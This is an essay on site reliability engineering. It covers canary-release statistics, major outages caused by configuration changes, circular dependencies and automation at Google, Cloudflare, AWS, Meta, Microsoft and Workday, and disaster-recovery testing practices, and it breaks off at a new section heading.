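Suppose a canary handles n requests without a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 successful requests, engineers can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Liguori describes a pipeline that waits for at least 100 requests to a particular function. If all 100 succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

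Most services fail occasionally anyway, so engineers have to compare the canary with the old version. The standard formula for the number of requests needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes roughly 24,000 requests in each group. A canary that receives 10 requests a second needs 40 minutes to collect them, and one that receives a single request a second needs almost seven hours. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.11% takes about 1.6 million requests in each group.

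False alarms also add up. At 5% significance, an operator with 300 harmless rollouts a day would stop about 15 of them, even if it checked only one metric per rollout. A stricter threshold reduces this number, but the canary then needs more requests to detect a real fault.

Both calculations assume that later requests will resemble the canary's. Suppose new code crashes whenever it reads a record with a blank field, and no such record exists during the canary. A billion successful requests would put the upper bound at three failures in a billion, but every request could fail on the day somebody adds such a record. A longer canary helps with conditions that recur, such as the daily traffic peak, but not with conditions that first arise from a later change.

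### Four changes that went everywhere at once

Google had a failure of this kind on 12 June 2025. Two weeks earlier, it had added new checks to Service Control, a program that enforces quotas and other policies for Google Cloud. The new code went out region by region, according to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, but the faulty part did not run during the rollout because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. Google then added a policy with blank fields. Because quotas apply globally, the database copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code could not handle the blanks, and Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

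The code had a "red button" for turning off the faulty path, as a fuller copy of the report from the software company Ventrata shows, but it had no feature flag. The button could shorten an outage, but a flag would also have let Google enable the checks in a few places first. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google's view that with a flag it would have caught the problem in staging. I think Google would also have had to test a policy with blank fields there. Even without that test, enabling the flag in only one region would have confined the crashes to that region.

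The security company CrowdStrike caused a larger failure on 19 July 2024, when it sent a file of new detection rules to all its customers' Windows computers at once. Its software runs deep inside Windows, and about 8.5 million machines crashed. According to CrowdStrike's review, the company released the software itself in stages but sent out detection rules immediately so that customers could respond to new attacks. The new rules used 21 input values, while the program supplied 20. Earlier rules had accepted anything as the last value, so the mismatch had done no harm until then. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not start up properly to receive the correction, so people had to delete the file by hand.

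Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, and uses a machine-learning model to detect automated traffic. A file lists the traits, or features, that the model uses. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine, because attackers change their methods quickly. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in the file (Cloudflare, 2025). The file then listed more than 200 features instead of about 60, and the program that read it crashed because it had room for only 200.

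Engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, which made the failure harder to diagnose. Each new version of the file could be good or bad, depending on which part of the database produced it, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers at first suspected an attack, and it took about three hours from the first errors to get most traffic flowing normally. A canary that only counted errors would have missed the problem for customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software. They saw no errors, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people.

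On 5 December, Cloudflare failed again, this time for 25 minutes and 28% of its web traffic. Its engineers were protecting customers from a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The flaw had the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to TechInformed. The protection required a larger memory buffer, which the engineers introduced gradually. An internal testing tool did not support the larger buffer, so they turned the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. Nobody had used that switch on this type of rule before, and it exposed a bug that was many years old (Cloudflare (2025)). The seemingly harmless change had skipped the gradual rollout that the urgent one went through. Once the engineers knew what was wrong, the fast system let them reverse the change in about a minute.

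### Treating configuration and data like code

All three companies already released software in stages, but they let data or settings that controlled it skip those stages. The obvious fix is to release data and settings the same way as code. AWS was doing this by 2020, when Liguori wrote that settings and feature flags had their own pipelines with the same waits and automatic rollback as code.

Cloudflare announced a similar policy in *Code Orange* (2025), two weeks after its second outage. The programme took priority over all other work and was due to finish by the end of March 2026. Until then, a configuration change could reach 90% of the company's servers within seconds, a speed Cloudflare concluded was rarely necessary.

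In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that the work was complete. Most internal configuration changes now go out gradually. A new system called Snapstone can package any setting or data file, release it in stages and roll it back if measurements get worse. A program that can't read a new file keeps using the last good one where possible. If there isn't one, some programs let traffic through with reduced features, which would have kept websites online in November. The service that runs customers' own programs now has separate copies for different groups of customers, and free customers receive each change first. Cloudflare also wrote mandatory coding rules, and AI reviewers check code against them. One rule bans the shortcut that turned an unreadable file into a crash in November.

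The programme itself caused an outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, describe an attempt to automate the risky manual job of removing blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. The new task was supposed to request only the blocks awaiting deletion, but it left a value empty, received a list of all blocks and began deleting them one after another. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that a reliability improvement had contributed to the incident.

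The task withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that rate, it would have withdrawn the rest in about another two and a half hours. The gradual pace limited the harm, but no automatic check stopped the deletions, and stopping them did not bring the blocks back. Cloudflare's servers had also lost the settings that connected about 300 of the blocks to its services, and full recovery came six hours after the outage began. Cloudflare then planned to add an automatic cut-off for unusually fast or broad changes and to keep copies of the data that it could restore quickly.

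Cloudflare says the finished programme would have prevented the outages of November and December. This is plausible, because both faults appeared as soon as the changes went live, and a staged release would have exposed only a small share of traffic to them. The two outages are weaker evidence that the programme will prevent future ones, which may come from faults that take longer to appear or from the configuration changes that still bypass the stages.

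### When a fix is urgent

When a change fixes a problem, a slow rollout leaves some users exposed to that problem for longer. If a security update takes five days to reach every region, attackers have five days to exploit the flaw in the last region. In early 2018, Microsoft had to update millions of Azure machines quickly because of Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that threatened customers' data.

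AWS handles emergency changes by shortening the waits while keeping every stage. Its most senior engineers examine the change, the team keeps other changes out of the pipeline, and people watch the release. This process takes a lot of expert time, but it is practical because AWS considers such emergencies extremely rare. It would not work for Cloudflare's file, which changes every five minutes. Cloudflare would produce 144 newer versions during a 12-hour wait.

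A much shorter canary can still be useful on a large network. If 1% of the servers receive 10,000 requests a second, they receive 24,000 in under three seconds. CrowdStrike's file and both of Cloudflare's changes did their damage almost immediately, as did Google's policy once it reached a region. Testing each of the four on a small share of machines for a few minutes would probably have revealed the problem, with little loss of security. CrowdStrike would have needed to notice which computers had stopped reporting, since a crashed machine may not be able to send an error message.

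A canary this short does not protect against slow faults, such as a program that gradually uses up its memory, or against faults that appear only at the daily traffic peak. Engineers can keep measuring after the release and roll back later, but by then the change is everywhere. That may still be less risky than delaying the fix for a flaw that attackers are already using.

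## Hidden and circular dependencies, and tests of recovery

A rollback works only if engineers can log in and their deployment tools are running. Those tools are services too, and they may depend on the system that has failed.

A service has a hard dependency on another if it can't do its job without it. For example, many AWS services need the DynamoDB database and failed when it did in October 2025. With a soft dependency, the service can carry on, but with slower or poorer results. An online shop can still sell goods when its recommendations are missing. A soft dependency can also become hard, as a cache does when traffic grows too heavy for the database behind it to handle alone. A hidden dependency is one that the people responsible for a service don't know about. In a circular dependency, two or more systems each need the other in order to start or recover.

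### A cold start that cannot begin

Circular dependencies arise by accident. Suppose a company has a login service, a database and a store for other programs' settings. The login team moves its accounts from a local file to the database, so that a broken disk can't destroy them. The database team moves its settings into the settings store, so that one change reaches every machine. Then a security review requires the settings store to get a credential from the login service whenever the store starts. Each change is an improvement, but together they create a circle that is easy to miss, because each team looks only at the service its own depends on directly.

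| Service | What it needs in order to start |
|---|---|
| Login service | Accounts from the database |
| Database | Settings from the settings store |
| Settings store | A credential from the login service |

Suppose three services form a cycle in which each must fetch data from the next when it starts. Once running, each keeps that data in memory, so the cycle does no harm. If one service stops, it can restart because the other two are up. If two stop, engineers can restart them in the right order. A team could therefore test the failure of each service and each pair and find nothing wrong. But if a power cut stops all three, none can start, because each needs data from another that is also down.

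A group of services can start from nothing only if each can start after everything it needs, which is impossible when their dependencies form a cycle. Operators can break the cycle by starting one service without the service it depends on. For example, a database that normally reads its settings from a settings store can start first if it keeps a copy of its last settings on disk. The login service can then start, followed by the settings store. Such a copy is easy to prepare in advance but may be hard to improvise during an outage.

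### The Facebook outage of 4 October 2021

Facebook, now Meta, connects its data centres through a private backbone of fibre-optic cables. During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess capacity disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook (2021) explains that an audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

A safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's DNS servers sit in smaller sites at the edge of its network. Each site gives the rest of the internet routes to its servers, and withdraws those routes if it can't reach the data centres. This is sensible when one site has a bad connection, because other sites can answer instead. But now every site had lost contact, so they all withdrew their routes, and nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still running.

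In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Martinho and Strickx describe the outage as seen from Cloudflare. Cloudflare saw a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC, and facebook.com stopped resolving about ten minutes later. Apps and people kept trying to reach the site, and DNS servers around the world had to handle 30 times as many queries as usual.

Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network or over the separate "out-of-band" network meant for emergencies. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work*, employees were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's login system. The engineers needed the network to repair it, so they had to send people to the data centres. These buildings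 are hard to enter, and their routers are designed to be hard to modify even with physical access. The name facebook.com began to resolve again at about 21:20, five and a half hours after it had stopped.

Restarting was also risky, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged anything from electrical systems to caches. Engineers brought the load back gradually, as they had practised in drills, although no drill had cut off the whole backbone.

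Facebook argued that strict physical security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event. *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes the security consultant Fred Cohen, who was harsher and said that no single act should have such consequences. These views are compatible, since Facebook could limit how much of the backbone one command can affect without making its buildings easier to enter.

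### Monitoring that needed the system it watched

Later that month, the gaming platform Roblox, which had about 50 million daily players and over 18,000 servers, was down for 73 hours. Its services found each other through Consul, a directory program that ran as a single cluster of ten machines. The programs that scheduled work and supplied passwords also needed Consul. On 28 October, the typical time to write a value to Consul rose from under 300 milliseconds to 2 seconds, and within hours the whole platform had failed.

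The monitoring systems that would have helped explain the slowdown also depended on Consul. Engineers suspected faulty hardware, then heavy traffic, then a rush of programs reconnecting (Roblox, 2022). They moved Consul to machines with twice as many processor cores, restored an earlier copy of its data and cut back the services that used it, but Consul kept slowing down.

About two days into the outage, engineers found that a new feature, meant to make Consul more efficient, caused contention when many reads and writes happened together. The bigger machines had probably made this worse. A staged rollout had not prevented the outage. Roblox had enabled the feature gradually over several months and extended it to the service that routes traffic only the day before. HashiCorp, the company that makes Consul, later found a separate fault in the library that stored Consul's log. To add 16 kilobytes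 or less to the log, the library also wrote a 7.8-megabyte list of free space, almost 500 times as much data.

Consul was stable 54 hours into the outage, but the platform needed another 19 hours to restart. The tool for deploying its caches, which normally handled a billion requests a second, could adjust running caches but was poor at building large ones from scratch. Engineers then let players back in steps of roughly 10% to avoid overwhelming the cold caches. Roblox says the missing monitoring data severely hampered the diagnosis, though it doesn't estimate how many hours this added. The company has since made its monitoring independent of the systems it monitors.

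### Finding dependencies before they matter

Operators can start by mapping the dependencies between their services. *Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes how Facebook made such a map for Maelstrom, its system for moving traffic out of a failing data centre. Teams answered questionnaires about what their services would need in various disasters, and engineers added the calls they found in traces and logs. On the map, a dependency is strong if it affects correctness and weak if it affects only performance and reliability. In a disaster, operators may ignore weak dependencies to save time.

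Such maps are incomplete, partly because traces from normal operation can miss things that a service needs only when it starts. During one test at Facebook, operators brought web traffic back to a data centre without first restoring a backend service that it needed. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic until the operators restored the backend more than five hours later. Facebook then added the dependency to its procedures.

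Blocking dependencies is a more direct test. Meta (2022) introduced BellJar, a framework for checking how the most basic systems recover from the worst outages. Engineers run a system in an environment that blocks nearly all of Meta's supporting services and check whether the system can still start. In the example above, a test that blocked the settings store would have failed as soon as the database came to depend on it, long before any power cut.

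Meta runs these tests in its release pipelines. They are especially important for Twine, the system that starts and manages programs in Meta's data centres, because Twine also manages the programs that make up its own control plane. An article for Meta's engineering conference, @Scale (2026), describes a dependency inversion between Twine's schedulers and the coordination service Zelos, meaning that a more basic service relied on a less basic one. Engineers fixed it by putting Zelos under a separate root scheduler.

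According to Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026), the tests find most if not all such risks before release. For any they miss, Meta has a recovery kit that can start Twine's services without Twine. The company says it has resolved its circular dependencies, but outsiders would find this claim hard to verify. Engineers rarely need the recovery tools, so Meta makes its teams practise with them.

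Emergency access has to be separate too. The day after the Facebook outage, Mauch (2021) reminded other network engineers in *Disaster Recovery Process* that most out-of-band systems run over the internet. His advice included printing a list of emergency contacts and testing a backup conference line. A separate route costs money, gives attackers another way in, and may turn out to be broken if nobody uses it.

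### Static stability

Operators can also design a system to rely less on its dependencies. One way is static stability, where a system keeps working when its control plane fails, as AWS intends its data planes to do. Many of Roblox's services could probably have kept communicating for a while if they had saved the last addresses they received from Consul.

Static stability also affects how much capacity an operator needs. Suppose a service needs 300 servers and runs 100 in each of three availability zones. If one zone fails, the operator must start 50 more servers in each of the others. That requires a working control plane at a time when many other customers are also trying to start servers. If the service instead runs 150 servers in each zone all year round, 50% more than it normally needs, losing one zone still leaves 300 and the operator doesn't have to start any.

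Old state can also be wrong. Saved addresses become useless as machines fail and programs move, and a server that can't get updates may keep accepting a cancelled password. Facebook's DNS servers, by contrast, stopped announcing their routes when they lost contact with the data centres. If they had kept announcing them, users would still have been cut off from the data centres, but some internal tools might have kept working.

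### Switching off data centres on purpose

The chaos experiments described earlier mostly disable one service for a few users, so they can't show whether a whole site can recover. Google has run larger exercises since 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. DiRT stands for Disaster Recovery Testing, an annual event that lasts several days and involves hundreds of staff.

*Weathering the Unexpected* describes a simulated earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View. The organisers took down a data centre that housed internal systems. Some teams had planned to run their services from their workstations instead, but the organisers had disconnected the headquarters as well. The outage also broke authentication, locking most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over on-call duty, but redirecting the alerts required a system that the exercise had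 disabled.

Many of the weaknesses involved people and procedures. In the first exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. The next time, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. When a data centre had to buy diesel for its generators without its usual approvers, nobody there knew where to find the emergency spending procedure. An employee offered to put the six-figure cost on a personal credit card.

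DiRT has caused accidental outages and lost revenue. To limit the harm, teams can exempt services that they already know would fail. Google counts exempt services as having failed the test, but they may have other weaknesses that remain hidden.

Facebook started Project Storm after Hurricane Sandy made its engineers wonder what would happen if they lost a whole data centre (Data Center Knowledge, 2016). In 2014 the company turned one off for a day (Data Center Knowledge, *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency*, 2014).

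By 2018, Facebook was also using Maelstrom for weekly drain tests, which moved traffic out of a data centre without users noticing. The quarterly storm tests also stopped the copying of data and isolated the data centre from the network. The earliest drain tests took more than 10 hours and uncovered many unknown dependencies. Later, Maelstrom could move all user traffic out of any data centre in under 40 minutes.

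Facebook used the same procedures in more than 100 real incidents, which is better evidence than most testimony about chaos engineering. In one incident, cable cuts removed over 85% of a data centre's backbone capacity, and operators moved all its traffic elsewhere in about 90 minutes. However, the evidence includes no comparison with a company that didn't practise. Maelstrom is also designed for disasters that affect only part of the infrastructure, so it could not have helped in October 2021, when every data centre was cut off.

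Meta has since begun cutting power to entire regions without warning. A region is typically 50 to 60 times as large as the units Meta had previously tested this way, and millions of services have to start and find each other at once. Engineers began with regions not yet in use, then tried the newest and smallest live ones, and finally large regions that held important storage and AI work. They found that the signal to shut down services also shut down the control plane sending it, so some services never received it. The control plane now ignores shutdown signals related to power. These exercises have mostly tested storage and databases, and Meta has not yet extended them to regions serving live user traffic.

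### A recovery site that damaged production

On Friday 13 November 2026, preparation for a disaster caused an outage at Workday, whose software handles payroll and personnel records for more than 11,500 organisations. Moon (2026) reports in *Outage at HR platform Workday locks millions of employees out* that staff could not clock in or see their pay.

Workday told customers, in a notice quoted in Digital Matters' *Workday Outage* (2026), that services at its recovery site "unexpectedly connected to Production databases" while it was validating weekly maintenance there, and left data inconsistent. Workday took customers' systems offline at about 5:15 p.m. Eastern time and said it had restored service by 11 the next morning. The notice mentions one data centre, but a spokesperson mentioned two. Hochstein writes in *Incidents in the news* (2026) that the recovery services wrote to the production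 databases. Hochstein could find no public report from Workday.

A recovery site is hard to isolate because it has to resemble production closely enough to take over. If its services have the same settings and passwords as the originals, one wrong address can connect them to the live data. Facebook's storm tests block traffic in the network, which protects production even if a program's settings are wrong. Workday has not said which barrier failed. Workday still has to maintain the site. Nevada System of Higher Education's *Resolved* (2026) shows that Workday began preparing to switch to disaster recovery when the same data centre had trouble in August 2026.

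### Whether zones fail independently

Recovery plans usually assume that another site is healthy. Suppose each of two zones is down 0.1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at once for about 30 seconds a year. But if a shared cause takes out both for one day every ten years, it adds an average of 2.4 hours a year, more than 270 times as much, so it matters far more than the reliability of either zone.

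War is one such cause. In March 2026, drones struck several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). Drone activity disrupted the sites again weeks later, and customers had to move their work to other Amazon data centres. Separate buildings with separate power supplies protect against a fire or a cable fault, but not against an enemy who attacks several sites, and customers who kept a backup in the other country were still exposed to the same war.

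It is unclear how many zones failed at the same time. AWS promises to publish a summary, after closing the event, of any total power failure or other event that affects a significant share of a service. In July 2026, its list of these summaries had none for the strikes.

Google's London failure in October 2026 was closer to the kind that zones are designed to contain. A fault in an underground cable cut the main power supply to one of the region's three zones. The controller that should have handled the loss was misconfigured and did not check both the voltage and the physical position of a breaker, and services had problems for about six hours. The outage affected Royal Mail and several large banks, even though the cable fault stayed within one zone. Some of these organizations may have run important systems only in that zone, or relied on it without knowing. If Google used the same controller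 settings in the other two zones, they had the same hidden defect, which would have appeared only when they lost power.

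## Outages caused by automation and protective tools

The controller that failed in Google's London data centre was meant to protect the site from power cuts. Several other recent outages also began, spread or lasted longer because of automation that was supposed to keep a system healthy.

Operators can't do without such automation. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a service like the DynamoDB database needs hundreds of thousands of DNS records to direct users to its load balancers. Automation updates the records when AWS adds capacity or hardware fails. A person updating one record a minute would need 5,000 hours to update 300,000, and meanwhile users would keep trying to connect to load balancers that no longer worked.

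Automation repeats a mistake as quickly as it does useful work. It can act on stale information, change too much of the system at once, remove healthy capacity, or overload other systems. The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 began when automation acted on stale information, and it lasted much longer because of overload and the removal of healthy capacity.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Two kinds of program manage DynamoDB's DNS records in AWS's Northern Virginia region. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly produces a new plan, which lists the load balancers for each endpoint (an address that programs connect to) and how much traffic each load balancer should get. An Enactor copies the plan into AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently in three availability zones, so the others can continue if one fails.

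Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then updates the endpoints one after another, which is normally quick. Late on 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow and had to retry several endpoints. The plan numbers in this table are invented, but the order of events comes from AWS:

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Record for the main endpoint |
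|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 | | Plan 99 |
| 2 | Retries other endpoints | Applies plan 140 to every endpoint | Plan 140 |
| 3 | Writes plan 100 | Starts to delete very old plans | Plan 100 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 100 | Empty |

The slow Enactor's check was correct in step 1 but out of date by step 3. Deleting old plans was also reasonable, as long as none was in use. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the deletion removed every address for DynamoDB's main endpoint in the region, so programs could no longer open new connections to the database through it.

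The automation could not repair the record because losing the active plan had left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying a new one. AWS does not explain further, but perhaps an Enactor had nothing left to compare its new plan with. Engineers traced the outage to the DNS records at 12:38 a.m., got some internal services and tools working by 1:15, and restored all the records by 2:25. Customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes, as their computers discarded old DNS answers.

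The original fault lasted just over two and a half hours, but the whole event lasted fourteen and a half. EC2, AWS's virtual machine service, has a server manager that holds a lease on each physical server and must renew it every few minutes. Renewal requires DynamoDB, so leases expired during the outage. Existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

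When DynamoDB returned, the manager had so many leases to restore that its attempts timed out before finishing. It queued them again and made no progress, a metastable failure like those described earlier. AWS had no established procedure for this recovery, and engineers tried several remedies. At 4:14 they began to throttle incoming work and restart some of the manager's machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 the manager again held a lease on every server.

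EC2 could now start virtual machines, but many had no working network connection because the system that sends out network settings had its own backlog, which it cleared at 10:36. Meanwhile, the health checks for AWS's Network Load Balancer began using new virtual machines whose network settings had not fully arrived. Some checks failed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were healthy. The results alternated between failure and success, so the health-check system kept removing working machines from DNS and putting them back.

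This also overloaded the health-checking system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover between zones, which took more capacity out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. At 9:36, engineers turned off the automatic failover, which returned the healthy load balancers to service and ended the connection errors.

Some services took longer to recover. When login credentials expire on a machine used by the data-analysis service Redshift, automation tries to replace the machine. EC2 could not supply new machines, so some Redshift clusters were stuck halfway through the replacement and could not answer queries. AWS restored the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, almost 26 hours after DynamoDB recovered.

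AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, test how EC2's server manager recovers, and throttle the system that sends out network settings based on the length of its queue.

### Acting on too much at once

In February 2026, the Cloudflare clean-up task described earlier began to delete every block of customers' internet addresses because its request left a filter's value empty. The filter was for selecting blocks marked "pending delete", but Cloudflare's database program ignored it when the value was missing.

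Cloudflare's engineers had tested how a customer would remove a block, but not how the task would behave when it ran by itself. Tuber and Trumic add that the test data did not resemble production closely enough. Cloudflare noticed failures on the website for its own DNS service 17 minutes after the task started, and engineers took another 33 minutes to find and stop the task. Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline shows 5 hours and 7 minutes between the first withdrawal and the last repair.

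Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a similar failure on 2 February 2026. A recurring security job that turned off anonymous access to storage accounts did so for accounts that needed it, because of a data synchronization problem. Many of these accounts held software that Azure installs on new virtual machines, so customers in many regions could not create or expand groups of machines. Microsoft had introduced the job region by region, but this did not limit how fast the job could act once it was running everywhere, and the bad data made it act on all regions within a short time.

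In July 2026, Microsoft's automation disconnected a data centre in its West US region, in California, and a safety check failed to stop it. Engineers needed to repair one optical network device. Before such a repair, software identifies the devices the work might affect and withdraws network routes from them, so that traffic takes another path. A defect made the software select every optical device carrying traffic out of the data centre.

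The safety check was supposed to confirm that at least one of two redundant paths would remain, but it examined each device separately. Suppose devices A and B provide the only two paths out of a data centre. Each passes the check because the other is still in place, even though removing both cuts off the data centre. In its final review, quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), Microsoft explains that the system was not designed to handle a whole data centre's devices in one request.

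*Microsoft's Californian outage* (Cooter, 2026) reports that Microsoft's preliminary review suggested a different flaw, in which the extra devices joined the list after the check. If so, repeating the check immediately before the withdrawal might have been enough to prevent the outage. If the final review is right, the same check would have passed again, and Microsoft needs one that assesses all the devices together.

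The routes disappeared at 14:44 UTC on 23 July. Services that ran entirely inside the region still worked, but traffic could not properly enter or leave it. The physical links looked healthy, and from outside the failure resembled a routing problem between Microsoft and other networks. Engineers stopped all physical work in the region but did not suspect the repair, because the preparations for it had failed and the equipment seemed fine.

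An automatic rollback system detected the failed devices and repeatedly tried to restore them, but it needed the connection that the withdrawal had cut. According to Barua's *The July 23 2026 Azure West US Outage* (2026), a successful rollback ran from 17:45 to 18:26, and the last services recovered at 19:41, almost five hours after the outage began.

### Removing healthy capacity

Health checks can also turn an overload into a longer outage. On 29 September 2026, a software update at Microsoft's Sweden Central region emptied a program's caches at the busiest time of day. The empty caches and two defects in how the program read its caches raised traffic to a backend service to about 20 times its normal level. This service provides account information for Azure OpenAI, through which customers use OpenAI's models. The backend service's machines ran out of network connections.

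Each copy of the backend service had to connect to a database to pass its health check. The database was healthy, but the platform restarted any copy that could not open a new connection, which left fewer copies to handle requests. Engineers added copies, processing power and memory without success. The service began to recover only when they changed the health check so that it no longer needed the database, at 15:40 UTC, more than five and a half hours after customers first had problems. Microsoft found the source of the extra traffic after the service had recovered.

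If a fault in one copy cuts its connection to the database, the new check will still pass and the copy will keep receiving requests that it can't answer. An operator can reduce this problem by looking at how many copies fail at once. When one copy in 100 fails, that copy is probably at fault and a restart may help. When half of them fail together, the likely cause is something they share, and restarting them will probably make matters worse.

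Protective equipment in buildings can remove capacity in the same way. On 29 May 2026, lightning cut the power to data centres in all three zones of Microsoft's West US 2 region. The backup generators worked, but parts of the cooling system developed faults and locked themselves off. Temperatures rose, and another safeguard shut down servers and storage to prevent damage. Microsoft brought cooling under control within two hours, but staff had to check the stored data before returning it to service, and the last effects ended 22 hours after the outage began.

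Microsoft noted in its preliminary review that the cooling controls seemed to prioritise protecting equipment over keeping the data centre running, because they stopped completely instead of continuing at reduced power. The shutdown of overheating servers is harder to criticise because, although it interrupted customers' work, it may have saved hardware and data that would have taken much longer to replace.

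### Overloading a shared system

A monitoring tool can overload the system it monitors. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a telemetry service, which collects measurements, across the clusters of machines that run ChatGPT and its other products. Every machine began sending resource-intensive requests to its cluster's control plane, which could not keep up. Engineers then had difficulty removing the service because they needed the overloaded control plane to do so.

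Routine maintenance caused a similar overload at Microsoft on 30 September 2026. Azure had paused operating system updates for a group of network gateways. When the pause expired, many gateways updated and restarted within a short time, and each requested its configuration from a shared control plane. An earlier change had made these requests slower to process, and they overwhelmed the control plane.

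Some of the gateways connected customers' own networks to Azure. Each had two copies for redundancy, and automated updates were supposed to restart one copy at a time. But a health check passed a restarted copy before it had its configuration, so the update moved on to the next, and some customers lost both. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, the affected gateways automatically loaded the last working configuration from their own storage and reconnected, while engineers were still looking for the cause of the overload.

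### Limits on automated action

Operators can limit how much automation may change and how fast, as Cloudflare planned to do after its February outage. The clean-up task withdrew about 22 blocks a minute on average. At that rate, a limit of 50 blocks would have stopped it after just over two minutes.

Such a limit also prevents automation from responding fully to a large real failure. Suppose a service has 100 servers and automation may remove at most 10 that fail health checks. If faulty checks reject every server, 90 stay in service and users notice little. But if 40 servers really fail, 30 of the 90 left in service are broken, and a third of requests go to them until a person intervenes. A higher limit would help in the second case but do more harm in the first.

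Another safeguard is to check that a change is still valid at the moment it is made. An Enactor could compare its plan with the one in the record and write it only if it is newer, doing both in a single transaction. In the example above, the DNS service would then have rejected plan 100 because the record already held plan 140. The clean-up could also have skipped any plan still in use. Either check would have kept the record from becoming empty. AWS did not specify which protections it would add.

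Programs can also reject empty or extreme inputs. Cloudflare's database program could have treated a missing value as an error, and Microsoft's route software could have rejected a request covering every device at a data centre. Operators sometimes need to take a whole data centre out of service, but that should require a separate command and preferably a second person's approval.

Wrong inputs are harder to reject when they look normal. During the October 2025 outage, AWS's customer support site switched to another region as planned. AWS had designed the site to ignore its account-information system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid information, so the site locked out legitimate customers.

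People also need a way to stop automation. In these outages, engineers turned off AWS's load balancer failover, Cloudflare's clean-up task and Microsoft's security job. They first have to identify the program responsible, which took Microsoft's engineers about an hour and a half in February. The manual stop must also work during the outage, unlike the rollback system in West US. Stopping a protective program also removes its protection. While failover was off, from 9:36 a.m. until 2:09 p.m. on 20 October, AWS's load balancers could not have switched away from a failed zone automatically.

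Work can also build up while automation is off, as the gateway updates did, so operators have to restart the automation gradually. Microsoft now plans to resume paused updates in stages.

### Whether automation does more harm than good

Outages caused by automation are easier to count than outages it prevents, because a prevented outage usually leaves nothing to report. A failure at a Microsoft network site in Toronto is a partial exception. The site had two paired devices. One failed at 10:58 UTC, and automation took it out of use. The other failed at 16:22, and the network began to lose data. Microsoft described the automation's earlier success in its review of the second failure. If the second device had kept working, the public would probably never have heard about the first. The second device failed because it was handling more connections. These may have included the first device's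 connections, which would have had to move there with or without automation.

Many outages involve automation, but this is weak evidence that automation is more dangerous than manual work. If automation makes 95% of the changes to a system, it will be involved in about 95% of the outages that changes cause, even if its changes are no riskier than a person's. Manual work also has risks, which is why Cloudflare wrote its clean-up task.

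A fair comparison has to estimate how long people would take to handle the faults that automation handles now. As a rough example, suppose automation handles 10,000 faults a year, each of which would otherwise cut off 0.1% of users for half an hour. It then prevents the equivalent of 5 hours of total outage a year. If it also causes one 14-hour total outage every two years, it adds an average of 7 hours a year, and users would be better off without it. But if people would need an hour to deal with each fault, automation prevents 10 hours a year, and users are better off with it. With 27 faults a day, people might well need more than an hour for each.

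Operators should be able to tell from their own records how often automation acts and how much harm its mistakes cause. The harm it prevents is harder to measure. An operator could have people handle a small random sample of low-risk faults and compare their results with the automation's, much as Netflix compares an experimental group with a control group. AWS also had a chance to measure this when it disabled DynamoDB's DNS automation worldwide, since any extra errors or delays during that period would indicate how much the automation had been helping.

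Of the cases described so far, Microsoft's results for Gandalf, the system that stops bad releases, come closest to such data. But Microsoft did not estimate how much harm the failures Gandalf caught would have done, and its eight-month study was too short to measure the harm done by automation's own worst failures. An operator that has one of these every few years would need decades of records, or records combined with those of other operators, to make a reliable estimate.

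## Automation surprises and the loss of operators' skill

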